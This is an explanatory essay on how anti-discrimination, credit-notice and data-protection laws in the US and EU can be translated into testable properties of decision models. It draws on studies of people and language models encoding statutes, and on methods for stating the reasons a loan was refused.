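# Turning legal requirements on automated decisions into testable properties of models

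## What the law asks of automated decisions and what can be tested

Banks, employers, landlords and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a flat or a benefit. Laws in the United States and the European Union require these organisations to give reasons for such decisions, treat like cases alike, avoid discrimination and decide accurately. Legislators wrote many of these duties with human decision-makers in mind. A model is a mathematical function, so before anyone can test whether it meets a duty, someone has to restate the duty as a property that the function has or lacks, such as "changing the applicant's sex never changes the decision". Lawyers, computer scientists and regulators have proposed many such restatements, and they disagree about which ones match the law.

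### The laws

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out detailed rules under the Act in Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), Congress covered only sex and marital status in 1974, then added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights in 1976. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court extended Title VII to neutral policies that employers adopt without intent to discriminate, unless "business necessity" justifies them. Lawyers call this doctrine disparate impact. Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, objects that the Court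 cited only one provision to support it, in a footnote. Regulation B contained a version of the doctrine until the CFPB's repeal took effect in July 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a lawsuit against the change.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires organisations to keep that data accurate, restricts decisions made by machines alone, and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind those decisions. Amendments are still being negotiated, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position in October.

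The EU equality directives forbid discrimination on listed grounds, including racial or ethnic origin and, at work, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains the two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation, and does not require intent. Indirect discrimination arises when a criterion that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group and the decision-maker cannot justify it by a legitimate aim and appropriate means.

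The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is structured as product-safety law. It places duties on those who build or use "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. These duties do not yet apply.

### A decision model and the system around it

A decision model is a function that takes facts about a person and returns a score or a decision. A small invented example will do for most purposes. A lender looks at four facts about each applicant: annual income in thousands of dollars ($I$), debt payments as a percentage of income ($D$), missed payments in the past two years ($M$) and years in the current job ($J$). The score is

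$$s = 300 + 5I - 4D - 60M + 10J$$

and the lender approves anyone with 400 points or more. That number is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes from no to yes. An applicant who earns $45,000, spends 30 percent of it on debt, has missed one payment and has been in the same job for three years scores 300 + 225 − 120 − 60 + 30 = 375. The lender refuses. Without the missed payment the score would have been 435.

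A real lender's model may have hundreds of inputs and a very long formula, but it is the same sort of object. Anyone with access can run it on any applicant, real or invented, as often as they like, which nobody can do with a loan officer. The law has long recognised such models. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the text of Regulation B, defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction, whether or not someone also weighs further information.

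That further information is about the system around the model, which includes the credit bureau that supplies the record of missed payments, the clerk who types in the income, the officer who can overrule a score, and the staff who handle complaints. If the bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, the model computes the score correctly from a false input, and the decision is wrong. The Act covers both human and mechanical evaluation. Official commentary that the Federal Reserve reprints applies it to "all methods of credit evaluation".

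The reasons a lender must give for refusing credit can depend on the stage at which it refused the applicant. Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone who scores below 380 and sends anyone who scores between 380 and 420 to a loan officer. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rules on notices, an applicant refused with a score of 375 must receive reasons drawn from the scored factors. If the officer refuses someone in the middle band, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. If an applicant passes the scoring stage with 450 but an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same facts. An auditor who has only the scoring formula could not tell which of these duties applied.

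Information also leaks between components. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank whose first model checks for money laundering and may lawfully use nationality and place of birth. That model passes a risk score to another model, which sets credit limits. The credit model never receives anyone's nationality, but its outputs can still depend on it through the risk score. A test of the credit model that treats the risk score as an ordinary input would miss this dependence.

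European law makes the same distinction less clearly. Meding points out that the AI Act defines the "AI systems" it regulates but does not define "AI model". A recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) states only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Computer scientists mostly study models, so their results address part of what the Act covers, and how large a part depends on the system.

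### When a property is testable

Ramadan and colleagues give an example of an untestable requirement, which is that loan-approval software must ensure people are "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". "Treated fairly" might refer to approval rates, mistaken refusals or something else. "Financial background" might cover income, employment history or address. Taken literally, the requirement would stop a lender from considering income. In their view, a usable requirement must specify whom it protects, which characteristics should not count, which facts the lender may use even if unequal results follow, and which notion of fairness applies.

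Once those points are settled, the requirement still has to be turned into a testable property, which is a statement about a model that a stated procedure can show to be true or false, or can estimate with a known error. This takes a defined quantity, a defined set of cases, a procedure and a pass mark. For example, a property might state that among everyone who completed an application in 2025, the approval rate for women, counted from the lender's records, is at least 90 percent of the rate for men. The quantity here is the ratio of the two approval rates. The test's writer chose the 90 percent pass mark, which does not come from any statute, and another team starting from the same vague legal wording might have tested for mistaken refusals instead.

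So a property can be testable and still be a poor translation of the law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), which concerns AI for courts, leaves testing to the fourth step of its programme, after sorting the requirements into categories and fitting them to a concrete area of law. That order seems right, because a team that starts with whatever is easy to measure will probably get precise results that don't answer any question a court would ask.

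### Four kinds of property

A single-case property concerns one person's input and output. When a United States lender refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is simple to check if we treat the notice as part of the output. If the applicant with 375 points receives a letter that gives "length of residence" as a reason, the letter is false, because the formula has no such input. The commentary also forbids omitting any factor that was a principal reason. This is harder to check because it depends on how the four factors are ranked, and the CFPB accepts more than one ranking method.

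A paired-case property compares the outputs for two inputs, usually inputs that differ in one respect. Suppose the lender adds age to its formula, with 10 points for applicants under 45, 25 points for those from 45 to 61, and 15 points for those 62 or over. Regulation B lets a statistically validated scoring system use age if it assigns no "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant, meaning one who is 62 or over. A value is negative if it is lower than the value for the most favoured younger group. If two applicants differ only in age, a 70-year-old scores 10 points lower than a 50-year-old, so the model fails, even though the 70-year-old would outscore a 30-year-old. A value is also negative if it is less favourable than the lender's experience warrants. Comparing pairs cannot test this, because it requires data on how older borrowers repaid.

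Computer scientists often use a broader paired-case property, which Ramadan and colleagues call individual fairness. It requires the same decision for any two people whose data differ only in protected characteristics. The four-factor formula automatically passes this test for sex because sex is not an input. Passing shows little, however, since other inputs may act as proxies for sex.

Population properties describe a model's outputs over a group of people. The most common is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the lender approves 360 of the men and 200 of the women. The rates are 60 and 50 percent, their ratio is 0.83, and the lender fails the 90 percent test above. If these thousand people are a random sample from a larger stream of applicants, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about six points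 either way at the 95 percent confidence level. The formula alone is not enough to calculate these rates, because they also depend on who applies. An advertising campaign aimed at recent graduates, for example, could shift them without any change to the model.

Accuracy is also a property of a population. A scoring system must be revalidated periodically to keep its validated status under Regulation B. One way to do this, the CFPB suggests, is to calculate the share of borrowers behind on their payments in each score band. If people with 500 points default as often as people with 420, the score no longer distinguishes their risk. The regulation refers to professional statistical standards rather than specifying how often a lender must check or how much decline is too much.

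Finally, a comparative property depends on what other models the lender could have built. A model that used a record of on-time rent payments instead of years in the job might predict defaults equally well and narrow the gap between men and women from ten points to four. Lawyers would call this model a less discriminatory alternative. Running only the original model would not reveal this alternative. Producing such a model proves that an alternative exists, but failing to find one may only show that nobody searched very hard.

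### Duties on people and organisations

Much of the law regulates what people do when they build and use a model, rather than the function the model computes. Regulation B gives a lender 30 days to notify most applicants of its decision. The AI Act requires risk management throughout a system's life, technical documentation and human oversight. It also requires an examination of training data for possible biases, and a model could behave well even if that examination was done badly. An auditor can check compliance with these duties from records and interviews, but not by running the model.

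*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes SR 11-7, Federal Reserve guidance on model risk for United States banks. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which meant that banks were to have staff who were competent to criticise a model, independent of its developers and influential enough to get it changed. The number of objections these staff raise would be a poor measure of whether anyone listens to them.

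Lists of technical requirements sometimes blur the boundary between properties of a model and properties of the software around it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* classes both calibration and logging as system-level properties. Calibration is a population property of a model, and means that events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Logging is a property of the software around the model, so a court's software can keep excellent logs even if the model is badly calibrated.

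### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule because it fixes in advance what counts as a breach. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, which leaves a judge or regulator to decide afterwards whether the driver took enough care given the road and the weather.

Regulation B contains both a rule and a standard in a single section. The 30-day deadline is a rule. For a business with revenues above $1 million, the lender need only give notice "within a reasonable time", which is a standard. The CFPB commentary treats notice within the ordinary deadlines as reasonable in every instance, so for a completed application, a letter on day 29 meets the timing requirement. If the lender sends a letter to a large business on day 45, someone has to weigh the circumstances to decide whether it was lawful.

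For testing, the difference lies mostly in the pass mark. A rule often comes with one. The AI Act speaks instead of "appropriate" measures against bias, of "sufficiently transparent" operation and, for systems that go on learning, of reducing certain risks "as far as possible". A tester who turns "appropriate" into "a gap of no more than five points" has made a decision that the legislature left open. The result may be good evidence for a court, but it does not replace the court's judgement. (The AI Act also relies on "harmonised standards", which are something else: technical documents from standards bodies. These may end up supplying some of the numbers that the legal standards lack.)

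Precise rules also have drawbacks. O'Shaughnessy argues that specific explanation requirements become outdated quickly, because models and explanation methods change faster than regulation, while flexible guidance can adapt. Even a precise rule doesn't guarantee a clear test. Regulation B flatly forbids lenders to take race into account, but people can still argue over whether using a postcode that closely tracks race counts as doing so.

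Each pairing below therefore matches a legal duty with the kind of testable property that comes closest to it, but a model could have that property while its owner breaks the law.

| Legal requirement | Where it appears | Closest kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| Give the specific reasons for a refusal | ECOA and Regulation B | Single-case |
| Explain the logic of an automated decision | GDPR | Single-case; paired-case if the explanation states what change would have altered the result |
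| Do not treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic | ECOA, Title VII, equality directives | Paired-case |
| Do not disadvantage a protected group without justification | Title VII, equality directives | Population for the disadvantage; often comparative for the justification |
| Keep the model accurate | Regulation B (validated scoring systems), AI Act | Population |
| Notify on time, manage risks, keep documentation, provide human oversight | Regulation B, AI Act | None: a duty on people and organisations |

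## How far different translations of one legal text agree

Two competent people can read the same legal duty and write different tests for it. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly by asking several people or several language models to encode one legal text, or rewrite it as rules that a computer can run. Encoding is a narrower task than designing a test for a decision model, but every such test involves some encoding, because an auditor counting breaches of a rule needs a version of it that gives a definite answer in each case.

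### What a translator decides

Translating Article 22 of the GDPR into a testable property requires many decisions about what the text means. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still provide safeguards, including human review on request.

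A programmer has to choose which facts determine whether a decision is solely automated. Suppose a loan officer confirms each of the software's refusals with a click. A program that checks only whether a human took part will classify these decisions as not solely automated, while one that checks whether the officer had the time and authority to reach a different answer will probably classify them as solely automated.

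"Similarly significant" surely covers the refusal of a mortgage but not a slightly higher price for shoes. Whether it covers a higher car insurance premium is unclear, so the program needs either a numerical threshold or a person to decide.

Then there is the question of how the exceptions nest. Suppose an applicant consented to an automated decision, but the lender offers no human review. Perhaps the exception for consent still holds, and the lender has merely broken a separate duty. Or perhaps the exception depends on the review, so that without it the right applies again. Let $D$ mean that the decision is solely automated and significant, $C$ that the applicant consented, and $H$ that human review is available. Leaving the other exceptions aside, the two readings of when the right applies are

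$$R_1 = D \land \lnot C \qquad\qquad R_2 = D \land \lnot (C \land H)$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". They give the same answer in every case except one, when $D$ and $C$ are true and $H$ is false. On the second reading, the lender should not have made the decision by machine at all.

Finally, some cases do not obviously fit the wording. Article 22 is easiest to apply when one organisation both runs the software and takes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score, and a bank then refused the loan. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A program that checked only the bank's final step could have given the wrong answer.

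### Open texture and the British Nationality Act

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is uncertain whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that better drafting cannot remove this uncertainty, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and their aims are unsettled for cases they have not considered. They wanted a quiet park, but had not decided how much quiet to give up for a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car. Whoever applies the rule to such a case has to make that choice.

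Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected in 1958 that even the supposedly clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. If veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck is plainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule forbids it. Hart's view suggests that a programmer should encode the clear cases and flag the rest for a human, but if Fuller is right, the programmer cannot always tell from the rule's wording which cases are clear.

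In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which became the standard example of encoding a statute. They wrote the 1981 Act as rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under one rule, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and had a parent who was then a citizen or settled there. Further rules define terms such as "settled". They left vague conditions, such as the "good character" required for naturalisation, for the program's user to judge.

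The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". In Prolog, a statement that the program cannot prove counts as false, so the baby qualifies as long as nobody has entered evidence about the parents. If foreign parents appear ten years later and someone adds that fact, the program reverses its answer. Whether the child should then lose citizenship is a serious legal question, and in this program Prolog's handling of missing information decides it.

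Philip Leith criticised the project the same year in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. He thought a statute's meaning depends on how courts and officials use it, so it was a mistake to treat one as a set of clear rules to be copied out. This criticism counts more against the wider ambition than against the program, because the team had chosen the Act partly for being fairly self-contained and did not propose to replace judges. Opinion has since moved some way towards Leith. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report that encoding was long regarded as near-literal translation, and that more recent researchers doubt the value of that approach.

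### People encoding the same rule

A speed limit should be about the easiest law to encode, because it contains a number and speeding is normally a strict liability offence, meaning that the driver's knowledge and intentions are irrelevant (Practical Ethics, *Strict-ish liability?*). Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, matched it with speed limits, and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that issued tickets.

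According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at the West Point military academy who had two weeks to do the work. One group was to implement "the letter of the law". Another received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Everyone had the same data, but the results ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every reading above the limit. The specification reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

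The numbers could spread so far even if every program compared the speed with the limit correctly. Suppose a car records its speed every second and travels at 68 miles per hour for ten minutes where the limit is 65. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. If it treats an unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence, it issues one ticket. If it allows a tolerance of five miles per hour, as many police officers do, it issues none.

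Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. That suggests many of them had not written the rule they thought drivers should live under. The success of the specification suggests that someone with authority over the rule could fix this by deciding on tolerances and repeat offences before programmers start work.

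Results were worse for bankruptcy law. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the United States Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to build a tool that would tell users whether the excerpt applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans. Courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so this part of the task had a right answer.

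Only two of the fifteen tools got it right, one from each type of team. Several teams thought that a person could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair noticed that this seemed wrong but kept it because that was how they read the text. In the mixed teams, the law students often understood the provision but passed on outlines that did not cover people with several debts. The study had too few teams to establish that adding a lawyer makes no difference, and its results may not apply to professional software companies because the participants were students working for an afternoon. But the participants did not notice their own mistakes, so a team's confidence in its translation is weak evidence that it is correct.

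The excerpt also contains the vague phrase "undue hardship". Student loans can be cancelled if repayment would cause it. Six of the nine computer science teams simply asked users whether they faced undue hardship, and two borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' own criteria but made them stricter because that was easier to program. This distortion is harder to catch than a bug because each criterion looks reasonable and comes from a real case.

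### Language models encoding the same rule

Language models make it easy to produce many translations and compare them. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law, including Article 22 of the GDPR. Each model produced a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations, ending in a yes or no. Another step matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A solver then searched for every minimal set of facts on which two trees gave opposite answers. For the two readings of Article 22 above, the solver would return a single set, consisting of a significant automated decision, consent and no human review.

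The nine models produced 360 pairs of translations. Vernie and Grabmair excluded pairs with too little in common to compare, and about half of the remaining 304 disagreed on at least one set of facts. Some pairs disagreed on only one set, and one pair disagreed on 58,283. Even among the pairs with the most structure in common, only 42 percent were logically equivalent.

A pair counts as disagreeing if its two trees give different results on even one set of facts, however rare, so "half" does not mean that half of real cases would come out differently. The comparison also ignores any detail that appears in only one of the two trees, so it could miss further disagreements. A language model did the matching, and nobody could measure its accuracy. The models saw only the text of each article, without the definitions, guidelines and case law that a lawyer would consult.

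The individual disagreements are more informative than the totals. The AI Act bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, with an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Four models treated any law enforcement use as exempt, while another four exempted it only if the data had been lawfully acquired. Vernie and Grabmair found a similar dispute over the wording between the European Commission, in its guidelines, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In a case about unfair contract terms, one model mistakenly treated a rule about who must prove a fact as an extra condition. A raw disagreement rate counts both kinds of disagreement, although a lawyer could correct the mistake in minutes and settling the dispute over the AI Act takes a court or the legislature.

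Another test compares translations with an official version. The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit for something like building a wind turbine, using decision models that experts wrote by hand. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had the language model GPT-5.1 generate its own versions of 95 of these models from the Dutch Environment and Planning Act. Graus could compare decisions for 58 of them, using 13,080 combinations of inputs. The generated versions matched the official ones on 51 to 53 percent of combinations on average, even though GPT-5.1 had received the questions to ask and the possible answers. This means human experts had already made one of the hardest choices, which facts count.

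For the models that check whether an application is complete, the generated versions agreed with the official ones on about 60 percent of combinations on average. These models answer yes or no, so tossing a coin would match them half the time. Results varied widely. Graus generated each model five times, and for a third of the 58 models, the best attempt matched the official version on every combination. One version of a model for wind turbine noise had nearly the same structure as the official one but agreed with it on only 30 percent of combinations, while a quite different-looking version of a model for alarm systems agreed on all of them.

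Percentages like these can also make a translation look better than it is. One of the Dutch models has four yes-or-no questions, and only one of the 16 combinations of answers requires a turbine's owner to notify the authorities: the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, stands outside the North Sea and does not belong to a wind farm of three or more. A translation that never required notification would be useless, yet it would agree with the official model on the other 15 combinations, or 94 percent. Anyone who reports an agreement rate should also report which cases the translations disagree about and how often those cases occur.

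### A metric as a hypothesis

Translators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. In the contract case, two models misread another clause in the same way, so comparing them could not reveal the error. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach use ideas from the social sciences to explain the general problem in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Nobody can observe socioeconomic status directly, so researchers infer it from observable things such as income. In doing so they assume that income and status are related in a particular way, and that assumption can be false. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the same is true of creditworthiness, risk and fairness itself.

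A measure is reliable if repeating it under similar conditions gives similar results, and valid if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Ramadan and colleagues describe a well-known case in health care with the same problem. Software in many United States hospitals used the cost of patients' past care to measure how much care they needed. Costs are easy to record accurately, but the software underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with equally sick white patients.

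An auditor can check several parts of a measure's validity. Suppose an auditor measures the disadvantage that women face in lending by comparing approval rates. Content validity is whether the measure covers the whole concept. Approval rates don't if the lender approves women as often as men but charges them more. Convergent validity is whether different measures of the same thing agree, and measures of an explanation's faithfulness often don't. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people start using the measure. A lender that knows its approval rates are under scrutiny might discourage weak applicants from applying, which would improve the rates without helping anyone. The same checks apply to the four-fifths rule, a United States rule of thumb for spotting unequal selection rates.

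The analogy with measurement is weaker for some laws than for others. When a legislature enacts a number, such as a speed limit, the number is the rule, so it can't be a poor measure of something else. For a word like "discrimination", the best available check on a metric is to compare its results with decided cases. But courts revise their views, and Jacobs and Wallach accept that people disagree about what fairness is, not just about how to measure it. An auditor can show that a metric gives the wrong answer in cases that courts have settled, but can't validate it this way for cases still in dispute.

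### The formalism trap

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues make a more radical criticism in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They call it a "formalism trap" to believe that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. In their view, fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and a formula loses all three qualities.

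The objection about procedure fits discrimination law well. Suppose two employers use identical hiring software that selects fewer women than men, but only one has evidence that the software's test predicts job performance. That employer may win in court and the other may lose, although their models compute the same function. Whether a distinction is discriminatory also depends on context. Ramadan and colleagues note that the authorities may refuse to let blind people take a driving test, whereas an employer who refused blind applicants for a telephone job would probably be discriminating. Translation can also make a legal requirement less contestable, because people can keep arguing about a word in a statute, but once a programmer has chosen a formula, the argument may stop without anyone outside the company knowing that there was one.

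Ramadan and colleagues mention the trap, but treat it as a mistake inexperienced developers make when they specify too little. Selbst and colleagues argue that no amount of detail would be enough, because mathematics cannot decide which of several conflicting definitions is right. Both positions seem partly correct. A longer specification can handle the driving test by listing the exceptions, but it cannot handle the two employers, who differ in their evidence and not in their software. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to a company that announces that its model is fair because it passed a test than to an auditor who offers the same result as one piece of evidence.

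### Judges disagree too

Defenders of formal methods reply that human interpreters are no more uniform. United States federal courts, for example, disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Escher and colleagues explain that most follow the *Brunner* test, which requires debtors to prove that they cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Judges in two regional circuits weigh all the circumstances instead. A debtor in desperate and permanent poverty who never tried to repay fails the *Brunner* test but could succeed in those two circuits. Two programs that gave this debtor different answers would be reproducing an existing disagreement between courts.

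The comparison is limited because judges publish their reasons and the losing side can appeal, while a programmer's choice may go unnoticed in the code. A strict program also affects every driver on the road, not just those whom a single strict police officer stops.

Unlike a written judgment, a formal version can be searched by anyone for disagreements before a real person is affected. Vernie and Grabmair's solver found the exact facts on which the models disagreed about biometric systems, and a lawyer could see at once what the dispute was about. This works only if at least two translations are published, and it cannot find errors that all the translations share. It also leaves open who should resolve the disagreements. United States federal courts do not rule on hypothetical disputes, but regulators can answer in advance, as the CFPB does in its commentary on Regulation B.

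## Stating the principal reasons for refusing credit

The CFPB's commentary on credit refusals is closer to an algorithm than most legal texts are. It describes which reasons a refusal notice must state and gives two methods for identifying them. However, the commentary dates from 1985 and suits scorecards that add up points better than newer models, in which the effect of one factor can depend on the others.

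### What the notice must contain

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must do more than tell applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score or of its internal standards. Telling the applicant with 375 points "your score was below 400" would not comply, even though it is true.

The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must come from the factors actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender must disclose such a factor even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as in the commentary's example, "age of automobile". If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

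The wording must also match the factor. Under the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains sample letters, a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". However, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short".

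The regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors behind any credit score they used (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). Disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal itself.

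O'Shaughnessy identifies two purposes behind the duty. One is to educate applicants so that they can improve their finances or correct errors in their records. The other is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders will be less willing to discriminate if they must explain their decisions. These purposes can call for different notices. An applicant who hopes to reapply wants to know what they can change, but a notice that lists only those factors could hide the real basis of the decision.

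### The two example methods

The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system to refuse someone credit. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or those on which they fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

Here is how the invented lender's applicant would fare, with invented averages:

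| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the passing score | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 225 | 250 | 25 | 300 | 75 |
| Debt payments | −120 | −140 | −20 | −112 | 8 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −30 | 30 | −24 | 36 |
| Years in job | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Total, with the starting 300 | 375 | 410 | 35 | 514 | 139 |

The first method ranks missed payments as the leading reason, followed by income. The second ranks income first by a wide margin and shows some shortfall in all four factors. A lender that gave only one reason could lawfully name either missed payments or income for the same person and the same score.

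The methods also measure slightly different things. The first identifies what separated the applicant from people who were only just approved. The second identifies where the applicant is weak compared with everyone, so it can count as a weakness the lack of a strength that nobody needs for approval.

### The withdrawn circulars

For three years the CFPB had more specific guidance on complex models. Its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. O'Shaughnessy points to a footnote in it warning that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough. Many popular explanation tools work that way, by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one.

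When the CFPB (2023) announced a second circular, it warned lenders against "check-the-box exercises" that fail to tell people accurately why they were refused.

The CFPB (2025) withdrew these circulars in May 2025, along with other guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) noted that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The duty to send notices remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, and neither the withdrawals nor the 2026 repeal of the disparate impact provisions changed that duty.

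The practical loss seems fairly small. Appendix C already included the warning against ticking the closest box on a checklist when it isn't the factor the lender used, and that warning remains. The explicit warning about approximate models is gone, but the requirement that reasons "accurately describe" the scored factors could support the same conclusion.

### Dividing up a score difference

With a points formula, everyone can see how many points each factor contributed. Many newer models have no such breakdown. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at Wells Fargo, a large United States bank, proposed a way to construct one in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The bank later applied for a patent on the method.

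They start with a model that predicts the probability $p$ that an applicant will default, and a lender that refuses anyone whose $p$ is above some threshold. They work with the log-odds, $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise with $p$, so a high value is bad for the applicant, unlike in the points formula.

First, they group features that measure much the same thing. In their example, they reduce ten features to five groups: balances, age of the oldest credit account, utilization (how heavily the applicant uses available credit), late payments and credit inquiries. The later steps run the model on hybrids of two applicants. Without grouping, some hybrids would be absurd, such as a person whose credit card debt exceeds their total debt, and a model's output is unreliable for a person unlike anyone in its training data.

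Next, they choose a reference profile, a real or invented applicant whom the lender would approve. The refused applicant has higher log-odds than the reference profile, and the task is to divide the difference among the groups.

For a model that only adds up contributions, this is simple subtraction. If the reference profile is the average applicant near the passing score, the result for the lender's four-factor formula is exactly the "shortfall" column in the table above. For other models, Nair and colleagues use baseline Shapley values, which come from a method of sharing out the gains of a cooperative game. The calculation begins with the reference profile and switches one group at a time to the refused applicant's values, noting how much each switch changes the log-odds. Because a switch can have a different effect depending on what has already changed, the method averages over every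 possible order. The share of group $k$ is

$$E_k = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{k\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $K$ is the set of all groups and $f(S)$ is the output for a hybrid with the refused applicant's values for the groups in $S$ and the reference profile's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the groups in $S$ switch before $k$. The shares always add up to the whole difference. Five groups require only 32 runs of the model.

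Finally, the lender names the groups with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues tried this on a neural network trained on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. The threshold for refusal was a 25 percent predicted probability of default, and one refused applicant had a predicted probability of 29.4 percent. The method attributed 59 percent of the difference to the age of the oldest account and 36 percent to inquiries, so those would be the two reasons.

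Another applicant, at 85.8 percent, shows why grouping matters. Before grouping, the four largest shares belonged to account age and three measures of late payment, so a notice with four reasons would have listed the same problem three times. After grouping, late payments accounted for 76 percent and account age for 30 percent, with small negative shares for balances and utilization, on which this applicant compared slightly favorably.

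### Choosing the reference profile

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference profile to the lender. They note that it is common to use the best or nearly the best value of every feature, but suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider using the nearest point at which the lender would have approved the applicant, as in a counterfactual explanation, but note that every applicant would then have a different reference profile.

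In their example, they used the 75th percentile of each feature as the reference profile. This profile's default probability was only 1.6 percent, below the 25 percent threshold. The first applicant's log-odds of default were 3.24 above the reference profile's but only 0.22 above the threshold. About 93 percent of the difference that the method divided up was therefore irrelevant to whether the applicant passed.

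In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a reference profile close to the threshold. They reason that a notice should explain why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, and that applicants need to learn where they fell short of qualifying, not how they differ from an excellent borrower. The commentary's first method fits this argument and its second, the comparison with all applicants, does not, but both are equally lawful.

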